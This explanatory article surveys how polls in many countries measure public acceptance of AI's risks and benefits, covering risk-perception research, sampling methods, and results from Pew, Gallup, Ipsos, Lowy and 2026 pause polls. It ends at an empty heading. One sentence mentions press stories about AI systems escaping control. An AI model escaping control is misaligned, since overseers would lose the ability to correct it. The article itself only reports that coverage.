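# Would people accept the risks of AI for its benefits? What surveys in different countries show

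## What surveys measure when they ask about AI's risks and benefits

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) use the answers of a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks of it. Since about 2023, many have covered transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and societies as much as the industrial revolution did, and the possibility that it will kill very large numbers of people. Politicians, companies and campaigners cite the results when they argue over how fast to build such systems, often as evidence that the public would or would not accept the risk for the benefits.

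Few surveys ask directly whether people would accept AI's risks for its benefits. Pollsters often ask balance questions, such as "Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks?", which respondents answer using their own idea of how large the benefits and risks are. In a trade-off question, the interviewer describes what AI might bring, then asks respondents whether they would accept a given risk to get it, as in "Would you accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for these benefits?" Pollsters seldom attach a number to the danger.

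### Four different quantities

Reports of AI polls often fail to distinguish between four things. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks some harm is. That harm may be extinction (the death of all humans) or the wider category of catastrophe (an event that kills a very large number of people). Worry is how much the prospect troubles that person. Judgement on balance is whether a person thinks AI's good effects outweigh its bad ones. Risk acceptance is willingness to bear a stated risk in return for a stated benefit.

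A person's survey answers can look contradictory and still be consistent. A doctor might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand but lie awake over it because her children would live through it. She might think AI does more good than harm because it helps her diagnose patients, yet refuse to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits, since that is ten times the risk she thinks the world already faces. She may also think that nobody has the right to take such a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Her neighbour might put the chance at 10%, rarely think about it, consider AI bad on balance, and gladly accept the 1% risk because it is a tenth of the danger he expects. He seems more cautious than the doctor if judged by his estimate of the danger, but less cautious if judged by the trade-off question. His answer also shows a weakness in trade-off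 questions. Unless the pollster specifies what happens if people refuse, each respondent compares the offer with a private guess about the alternative.

Psychologists have a compact way of writing part of this down. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe a framework in which a person's readiness to take a risk equals perceived benefit minus perceived risk, with the risk multiplied by a personal weight:

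RT = PB − b × PR

The weight b stands for a person's attitude to risk. Suppose two people both score AI's benefit at 10 and its risk at 4. The first has a b of 1, so the result is 10 − 4 = 6 and they go ahead. The second has a b of 3, so the result is 10 − 12 = −2 and they decline. A poll that collected only these scores would not show the difference between them.

Published polls also show that people's views of AI's effect on their own lives can differ from their views of its risk to humanity. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, surveyed 1,413 adults by text message in October 2025. Of these, 61% said AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally, while one in four believed it presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. Even if everyone in that quarter was also in the 61%, more than a third of the sample thought AI created more problems than it solved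 for them but did not see it as an extinction risk.

### How safe is safe enough?

Research on what risks the public will accept is much older than AI polling. It began in 1969, when the American engineer Chauncey Starr, a specialist in nuclear energy, proposed to infer acceptable risk from what society already tolerated rather than by asking people. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that society has reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit for each activity by trial and error. Starr compared fatality statistics with estimates of benefit for mining, car travel, commercial aviation, electric power and other activities. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, that were about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could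 be eight times as dangerous. Starr also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and did not find the same neat pattern. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay, his cubic curve became nearly a straight line. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and, from just three points, roughly a sixth power for involuntary ones. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but another plausible method gave about $100. More basically, Otway and Cohen objected that accident records show actual risks, while people accept or reject risks as they perceive them. The method cannot be applied to an AI catastrophe, because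 there is no record of past ones.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they questioned people directly for a 1978 paper, "How safe is safe enough?". Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Others rated the risk of dying from each, giving the least risky a score of 10 and scaling the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become. An acceptable level was defined as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it. Participants thought most current risks were too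 high, and their ratings of current risk were only weakly related to their ratings of benefit. After they had adjusted the risks to acceptable levels, however, riskier items tended to be more beneficial, which supports part of Starr's claim.

The 1978 participants also scored every item on nine characteristics, including how voluntary the risk was, how new it was, and how well science understood it. These reduced to two dimensions. One, dread, covers risks that feel catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread matters most to ordinary people, and that the more of it a hazard evokes, the more they want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgments of the same hazards mostly follow expected deaths per year.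 An AI catastrophe would plausibly score high on both dimensions, so a respondent may refuse a 1% chance of one for reasons other than the expected number of deaths.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in August 2013 with 83 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years, though dread now mattered more. The results also show that perceived risk and acceptance can differ widely. Handguns had the highest average risk score, 77, against 64 for nuclear power. Yet the participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, while the average answer for handguns was close to no change. Some of this difference may be an artefact of using geometric averages, in which one person's "ten times safer" cancels another's "ten times riskier", so the handgun figure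 could hide strong disagreement. The sample was also small.

Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that people should judge a risk together with the benefits of the technology that produces it, and should consider the views of everyone exposed to it. By that argument, a poll that asks how much danger from AI is tolerable without mentioning its benefits is incomplete.

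According to *How people know their risk preference*, people's survey answers about their own appetite for risk are more stable than their choices in laboratory lotteries and better predict their real behaviour. When more than 3,000 respondents in that study explained their answers, they tended to point to risks they had chosen to take in their own lives. This is some evidence against the old suspicion that answers to hypothetical questions don't reflect what people would do. Not much of it carries over to AI, because nobody remembers having accepted a small chance of global catastrophe.

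### How AI entered the polls

Pollsters asked about AI several years before chatbots made it familiar. The European Union's Eurobarometer asked about robots and AI in 2017, and that year the American firm Morning Consult found that 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, followed with a broader survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for it in June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. After reading a short description of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it.

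Zhang and Dafoe then asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. More respondents expected it to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%), and the 34% included 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Yet slightly more people supported developing it (31%) than opposed it (27%), so at least 7% of the sample expected harm but did not oppose its development.

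The same survey gives a reason to be careful with perceived likelihoods. Respondents estimated the chance that each of 15 global risks, all able to harm at least a tenth of the world's population, would occur within ten years. Taken at face value, their answers implied that about eight would. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the same report, offers several explanations, including that people clustered around the middle option on the answer scale, 40–60%. If so, the estimates partly reflect the scale, and the percentage someone gives for an AI catastrophe may be a better guide to how they rank it against other dangers than to how likely they think it is.

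Polling expanded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and large numbers of people began to use AI knowingly. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The great majority of the questions measured what people believe about AI, and far fewer measured how they feel about it or what they do. Dreksler and colleagues found few good studies that repeat the same questions over time, and very little research from the Global South. The geographic gap has since narrowed, with surveys in 2026 reaching 37 countries.

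The organizations that run or fund these surveys have different aims. Polling companies such as Roy Morgan publish some surveys under their own name and run others for clients. Governments and international institutions commission surveys to guide policy, as with Eurobarometer. Universities also run surveys. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Technology companies, think tanks, campaign groups and philanthropic funders pay for polls too. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation, funded Zhang and Dafoe's work. Funders have some say over which questions are asked, and researchers bring their own views. After finding that the public ranked AI low among global risks, the Center for the Governance of AI called the gap between public and expert opinion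 a fruitful area for educating the public.

### What stands behind a percentage

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random from a complete list. These samples are slow and expensive to collect. Many AI polls, including YouGov's, instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. The company draws a sample from the panel and adjusts it.

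Pollsters use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others, to make a sample match the population on traits such as age and sex. Suppose a poll reaches 600 women and 400 men in a country with equal numbers of each. Each woman's answer then counts as 0.83 of a response and each man's as 1.25. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 35% of women and 47% of men supported developing AI. At those rates, the sample would show 39.8% support before weighting and 41% after. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels like technology more than other people of the same age, sex and education, the weighted result will still overstate support for AI.

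The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would normally move a result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, p is 0.5, the square root is 0.0158, and the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. Subgroups have larger margins, about 7 points for 200 young men within that sample. Weighting usually widens the margin further, because a few heavily weighted respondents can shift the total. The formula has no strict justification for an opt-in panel, but companies often publish the figure anyway, assuming that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample.

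A forced-choice question offers only opposing answers, with no middle option. In 2018, Northeastern University and Gallup reported that 77% of Americans expected AI's effect on work and life to be positive and 23% expected it to be negative, so nobody was counted as neutral or undecided. Zhang and Dafoe did count such people, and found that 28% neither supported nor opposed developing AI and another 10% did not know. If both groups had been forced to choose and had split as the other respondents did, reported support would have been 65% instead of 41%, without any change in opinion.

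The difference between two countries' results has a larger margin of error than either result alone. If two national polls of 1,000 people each find opinion split almost evenly, their results can easily differ by 4 points by chance. The margin of error also doesn't include errors caused by mistranslation or by failing to reach some people.

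## Whether benefits outweigh risks: answers by country

The British government commissioned an early comparison of countries ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. Between 9 and 13 October that year, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online in nine countries, with 1,090 to 1,164 people in each. One question was whether AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the largest group saw more risks than benefits in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the United States, and more benefits than risks in Italy, Singapore and South Korea. All nine countries are rich, so a gap between rich and poor countries cannot explain this split.

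Every year since 2022, the market research company Ipsos has run a survey called the AI Monitor, which asks people whether they agree that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives the results for 2025, when Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. On average 59% agreed, up from 55% in 2024 and 52% in 2022. Ipsos has changed its list of countries over time, so changes within single countries are a better guide to the trend. Agreement also rose within several countries between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. However, the statement covers only products and services, and someone who agrees with it may be thinking of route planners and photo search.

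The same survey asks whether AI products make people nervous, and sources differ on whether 52% or 53% said so in 2025. Stanford HAI's main chart shows nervousness rising from 50% to 52% in a year while excitement stayed at 53%. Its text later says nervousness rose three points and excitement fell one, which would make 53% nervous and 52% excited. The difference is probably due to China, with the chart including Chinese respondents and the text leaving them out. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. Chinese respondents were among the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. In a 30-country average, one country 30 points more excited than the rest raises excitement by about a point, and one slightly less nervous can lower a rounded 53% to 52%.

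In June 2026, Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society as a whole better or worse. The countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the UK, the United States and seven emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, rank the countries by the share who said better minus the share who said worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balances, followed by France, the UK and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Across all 15 countries, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

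The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks instead whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 25 countries. Pew questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. The table shows percentages for 15 of the 25 countries. Those who did not answer make up the rest of each row.

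| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| UK | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 |
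| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| Median of all 25 | 34 | 42 | 16 |

The Pew Research Center repeated the question in 37 countries in 2026 and found that a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. These medians can't safely be compared with those from 2025 because the list of countries grew by half. Within several countries, though, concern rose, by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia. It barely changed in the United States, where the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found 52% mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. Five years earlier, 37% had been mainly concerned.

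In September 2026, Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, published results from the first 37 countries of a survey that will cover 140. It interviewed about 1,000 adults or more in each country. In Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) concluded that optimism outweighs concern, although Western countries worry a great deal. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in Egypt, Palestine and the United States.

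Gallup also asked adults who had heard of AI whether it will mostly help or harm people in their country, and whether it will mostly make their own daily life better or worse. According to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), 93% of Chinese respondents answered favourably to both questions, as did 91% in Vietnam and 69% in Israel. In Singapore, 77% expected AI to help the country and 83% expected it to improve their own lives. More than two-thirds of Nigerians also expected AI to improve their daily lives. The press accounts conflict on the United States. Cave reports that 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica gives 36% as the share who answered negatively about its effect on the country. Cave's version is more consistent with Pew's American results, but both accounts place the United States among the most pessimistic countries.

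### How Gallup and Pew can both be right

Pew's 2026 survey also asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In 34 of 37 countries, people tended to expect fewer. Gallup found in the same year that positive feelings about AI were ahead of negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Both results can be right, because Pew's question was about jobs and Gallup's was about feelings.

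The two lists of countries differ considerably. Pew's report mentions at least nine rich Western countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States. Gallup polled seven, only three of which (Canada, the Netherlands and the United States) are among those nine. The other four were Britain, Ireland, Malta and New Zealand. Gallup also polled China and Vietnam, where hope was highest, and very poor countries such as Afghanistan and Malawi. With a different mix of countries, either pollster could have reported a different number out of 37.

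The lists cannot be the whole explanation, because some countries, including Canada, appear on both. In Gallup's survey, more Canadians had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, although Canada also ranked near the top for worry. Yet Pew names Canada among the countries where large shares of people expect job losses and wider inequality.

Differences between the questions explain more. Gallup first tried a single question, whether AI makes people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. It tested this and other drafts in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Participants resisted choosing between the two. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a South African man said AI could easily replace him at work and could also make the world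 better. Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion, so the same person could report both excitement and worry. The averages of 72% and 41% add up to 113%, so at least 13% of people, on average, must have reported both. Pew's question puts such people in a middle category, which was the most common answer in about half of the countries it surveyed.

Gallup's positive total of 72% also includes curiosity, which people can feel about something without approving of it. People who have just heard of a new technology are likely to be curious whatever they expect from it. The total would probably be lower if Gallup counted only happiness and excitement.

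A forecast about jobs measures something else again. Suppose that in a country of 100 people, 70 feel positive about AI and 60 think it will reduce the number of jobs. At least 30 people must then hold both views, and they need not be confused. An accountant might enjoy using a chatbot, think it will help her own work, and expect firms like hers to hire fewer juniors. Pew's own results separate the two in South Korea, where about seven in ten or more expect job losses, yet 61% are equally concerned and excited and another 21% are mainly excited. (Those figures leave at most 18% who are mainly concerned, so it is odd that Pew calls Israel the only country where excitement leads. Pew may be disregarding the South Korean difference as too small to be reliable.)

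People also judge AI's effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on others. Majorities of those aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries, but majorities expected it to have a positive effect on the country in only 18 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). One British participant in Gallup's test interviews was not very worried personally but was worried about jobs, especially for people starting their careers. People draw on their view of AI's effect on others when asked about national employment over 20 years, and more on their view of its effect on themselves when asked about their own feelings.

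Gallup asked its attitude questions only of people who had heard of AI. In Malawi only 12% had, so the Malawian results rest on about 120 people, with a calculated margin of error of about 9 points either way. Pew's percentages, by contrast, cover all adults, including many who said they were not sure.

### Richer countries, gloomier answers

In these surveys, people in wealthy Western countries tend to give the most negative answers. Pew found that worry about jobs and inequality is especially high in countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The seven rich Western countries in Gallup's survey, which Diego-Rosell calls the "worried West", all ranked near the top for concern. The five most negative countries in Public First's survey were all rich, while the four most positive were Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people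 in 47 countries found that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). That survey was online, and its Nigerian sample was more urban and better educated than Nigeria as a whole, but the differences between countries held after the researchers controlled for age and education.

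However, a country's wealth is only loosely linked to its people's attitudes to AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 36% were mainly concerned about AI in the 16 countries the World Bank classes as high-income, compared with 31% in the nine middle-income countries. The share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups.

People in India were among the most positive about AI in Public First's survey. In Pew's survey, only 19% were mainly concerned, but just 16% were mainly excited and about a quarter did not answer. Ipsos found that nervousness in India rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the most of any country it surveyed, while excitement rose 2 points.

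Several countries do not fit the pattern at all:

- Singapore is about as rich per person as the United States, but its people were among the most hopeful in Gallup's survey, and the largest group there saw more benefits than risks in 2023.
- Israel is the one country where Pew reports excitement ahead of concern in 2026.
- South Korea combines wealth and gloomy forecasts about jobs with the lowest level of concern that Pew found in 2025.
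- Brazil, a middle-income country, was nearly as concerned as the United States in Pew's 2025 survey. A year later it had one of the most positive balances in Public First's.
- Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Egypt, Malawi and Palestine were at the pessimistic end of Gallup's ranking, according to Crónica, although all are much poorer than the West.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell as saying that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. Pew's 2025 results cast some doubt on this. The share of people mainly concerned about AI was below the 25-country median in Germany (29%) and Sweden (31%), and just above it in France (35%). Concern is strongest in the English-speaking countries and parts of southern Europe. Sweden has since moved closer to them, after concern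 there rose 9 points in a year.

### Explanations for the pattern

Zhang and Johnson report that optimism in developing countries often goes with an expectation that AI will raise growth and widen access to opportunities. This would explain why fast-growing Vietnam and India are more positive than France or Germany. But expecting AI to bring growth is already a favourable view of AI, so the expectation may be part of the optimism instead of its cause. Gallup's results from its poorest countries also fit this explanation poorly. Afghans and Malawians have more to gain from growth than almost anyone, yet they were among the least hopeful. People may need to see growth around them before they expect a new technology to bring more, but none of these polls tests that.

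The way governments present AI may also shape opinion. Husan Chahal, who researches AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development and are eager for people to adopt it. This is one specialist's view, and it fits China, Vietnam and Singapore. The United States is a counterexample. As Crónica points out, the Trump administration promotes the AI industry on a large scale and has asked people not to spread pessimism about it, yet Americans remain among the most pessimistic people polled. Government promotion may improve opinion of AI only where people trust their officials.

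The exposure of office jobs is a better-supported explanation, at least for what people forecast. Chatbots do the kind of work that office staff do, and rich countries have more office staff. Zhang and Johnson report that concern about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level workers is especially acute in advanced economies, which fits Pew's finding that people in countries with higher GDP per person are more likely to expect job losses. Edward Lim, who directs a start-up accelerator's work in Vietnam, told Cave that people there are mostly excited because Vietnamese workers still compete with AI agents on cost. South Korea again shows the limits of this explanation, because people there expect job losses but are still not mainly concerned about AI. Some of the gap between rich and poor countries may also come from uncertainty. In many middle-income countries, people with less income and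 education were more likely to tell Pew that they were unsure how AI would affect jobs, which lowers the share who expect losses.

Americans have also heard a great deal about AI's dangers. Gault notes that in the months before Gallup's release, company insiders repeatedly told them that AI could end all life on Earth, and the press ran many stories about AI systems escaping control. Lim thought that similar news was making Singaporeans more concerned. But in many countries, the people who have heard the most about AI are not the most concerned. According to the Pew Research Center, 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Comparisons between countries don't clearly link hearing about AI to concern either. In 2025, Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI (53%) of any country Pew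 surveyed, and 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. The tone of the coverage could still matter, but these surveys did not measure it.

Trust in institutions explains the exceptions better than the other explanations do. In an Ipsos survey, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI. The share was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest. The order was similar when Pew asked in 2025 about regulating AI effectively, with 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia, 72% in Israel, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Singapore and Israel, the two rich countries that are most hopeful about AI, both have high trust, while Greece and the United States have low trust and high concern.

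These figures cover only a handful of countries. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their own country to regulate it, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Trust may make people relaxed about AI, or people who like AI may see little need for strict rules. In many countries the answers also depended on whether respondents supported the governing parties, so some of the apparent trust in AI regulation may be approval of the government in general. The two American figures differ by 13 points, which shows that small changes in wording and sample can affect results as much as differences between countries.

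Diego-Rosell offered another possible explanation for Egypt and Palestine, where Gallup found more negative than positive feelings about AI. People who already live with a lot of stress may carry it into their answers about AI. He added that Gallup's data cannot separate feelings about AI from wider circumstances. Differences in familiarity with AI don't consistently match differences in hopefulness either. Singapore, China, Israel and Vietnam are all more hopeful than the United States, where 23% use AI daily. The share of daily users is larger in Singapore, China and Israel, but it is only 12% in Vietnam.

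### Australia's repeated question

Most of these comparisons mix different questions, samples and years. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, avoids the problem of differing questions because it has asked Australians the same one three times. It tells respondents that AI use is becoming increasingly widespread, then asks them to weigh its potential benefits and risks and choose one of two answers: the benefits outweigh the risks to society, or the risks outweigh the benefits.

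The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Australians who said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026, while the share who said the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 45% to 34%. The 2026 poll questioned 2,013 people between 2 and 15 March, according to Property Update (2026). The margin of error is about 2 points for a sample of that size and about 3 points for the difference between two such polls, so the 12-point rise is far more than chance would produce. The rise also appeared across age groups, education levels and incomes.

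Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported that 65% thought the risks were greater by November 2026. The one-point change since early 2026 is well within the margin of error. Opinion therefore moved a great deal between 2024 and early 2026, then hardly at all while alarming news about AI was frequent, at least in the United States. This is slight evidence against the idea that each new wave of coverage makes people gloomier, although the people who were easiest to persuade may have changed their minds before the latest wave began.

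The Australian surveys also show how much the answer format matters. In Pew's 2026 survey, about 53% of Australians were mainly concerned, up from 49% in 2025. Lowy's 64% is higher partly because its respondents could not say they felt both ways. Concern still rose in both surveys.

### Why a favourable balance is not acceptance

It would be easy to read the Chinese or Singaporean results as consent to the risks of advanced AI. A balance question cannot support that reading, because each respondent supplies the size of the risk. Suppose that someone compares the expected benefits B with the everyday harms H and the chance p of a catastrophe multiplied by its badness L. She answers that AI is good on balance if

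B − H − p × L > 0

Let B be 10, H be 4 and L be 1,000. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the result is 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and she says the benefits are greater. If she is offered the same benefits with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the result is 10 − 4 − 10 = −4, and she refuses. Her favourable answer therefore shows only that she estimates p to be below 0.6%, not that she would accept whatever risk an expert or a company presented to her. People do not calculate like this, but the point holds for any rule under which a greater danger makes the offer worse.

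Many respondents probably don't consider the risk of catastrophe when they answer. Lau and Nugroho found that participants in Gallup's test interviews generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and Gallup's final definition names familiar tools and uses such as writing text, making images and answering questions. Most people who call that kind of AI helpful are not giving a view on systems more capable than humans.

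The British government's 2023 survey asked people in nine countries both whether AI has more benefits than risks and what should be done about the risks. In South Korea, the largest group thought AI had more benefits than risks. South Koreans were also the most likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In South Korea 56% agreed, compared with 40% in Germany, where the largest group saw more risks than benefits. In Singapore, the largest group also saw more benefits, and 76% wanted independent experts to test powerful AI for safety, the same share as in the UK and more than in the other seven countries.

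## Pause or continue: choices that put a price on caution

When pollsters ask whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, people can say yes without giving anything up. Pollsters can introduce a trade-off by asking what should happen next. A pause in development would deprive people of whatever benefits more powerful systems would have brought, and a slowdown would delay them. If only one country slows down, a rival may take the lead. Pollsters almost never specify how large these drawbacks or the dangers of AI are.

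### A pause in six countries

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States for the American news organisation Politico. It asked them to choose between two positions. One was that AI is already good enough, so developers should pause work on more powerful systems to reduce the risks. The other was that developers should continue, because those systems could bring significant benefits.

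In all six countries, more people chose to pause than to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK (Digi24, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*), while support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8% (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). In France, 48.3% chose the pause and 33.4% chose to continue (Loupia, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, 2026).

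Some press reports describe this as a majority for a pause, which overstates it. Only the British share was above half, and at 50.8% it was well within the poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points. It is safer to say that a pause was the more popular choice everywhere. Even if the lowest share for a pause (45.1%) and the highest share for continuing (39.8%) came from the same country, the gap there would be 5.3 points. For two answers a and b to the same question, the margin of error on the gap between them is

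1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

With shares of 45.1% and 39.8% in a sample of 2,000, the margin of error on the lead is about 4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone in any of the six countries.

Public First also asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% said that destruction was almost certain or the risk was significant or moderate. Loupia reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to say so than the others. Among Americans, 63% gave one of these answers (17% almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate). Another 22% thought the risk was very small or absent, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

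"Moderate" has no number attached, so people who chose it may have meant anything from one in a thousand to one in three. The upper end of the scale is easier to check against another poll. In October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans about the same danger, using a panel whose members Ipsos recruits at random. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That is close to the 37% who chose one of the two highest answers in the Politico poll. The similarity is reassuring but not conclusive, because the wording and the samples differed.

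In the United States, 63% of respondents rated the risk as moderate or worse, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause, though some of them were undecided. While 31% wanted to continue, only 22% thought the risk was very small or absent, so at least 9% chose to continue without believing that the risk was negligible. Some of that 9% may not have known how large the risk was. The rest come closest in this poll to accepting a risk they take seriously.

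In the days before the poll, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. These events may have made a pause seem more urgent and more practical to respondents than it otherwise would have.

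In all six countries, people tended to think that AI researchers were sincere in their warnings, and only 26% of Americans thought the industry was issuing them as a marketing stunt. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a YouGov poll taken after the same week's warnings. But Americans preferred caution long before the September news. In July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 Americans YouGov polled wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The news may well have added a few points to the share for a pause, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

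### Falling behind other countries

In a second question for the Politico poll, Public First asked whether it was acceptable for the respondent's country to fall behind others in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach, or whether it should stay ahead even at some risk. In Canada and the UK, 53% accepted falling behind. French respondents were almost evenly divided, at 42.6% and 40.2%. Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 leaned toward staying ahead, with nearly half saying the United States should not fall behind.

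The French result is informative because the same people answered both questions in one sitting. When caution meant losing benefits, the pause led by about 15 points. When it meant their country losing its position, neither answer led by more than 2.4 points. In the UK, the cautious share was about the same both times, at 51% and 53%. France is home to Mistral, the European Union's leading developer of advanced models, so French respondents may feel that their country has a lead to lose. That is a guess, and it would not explain why the British, who also have a sizeable AI industry, were less troubled by the idea of their country losing its position.

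### Other prices in American polls

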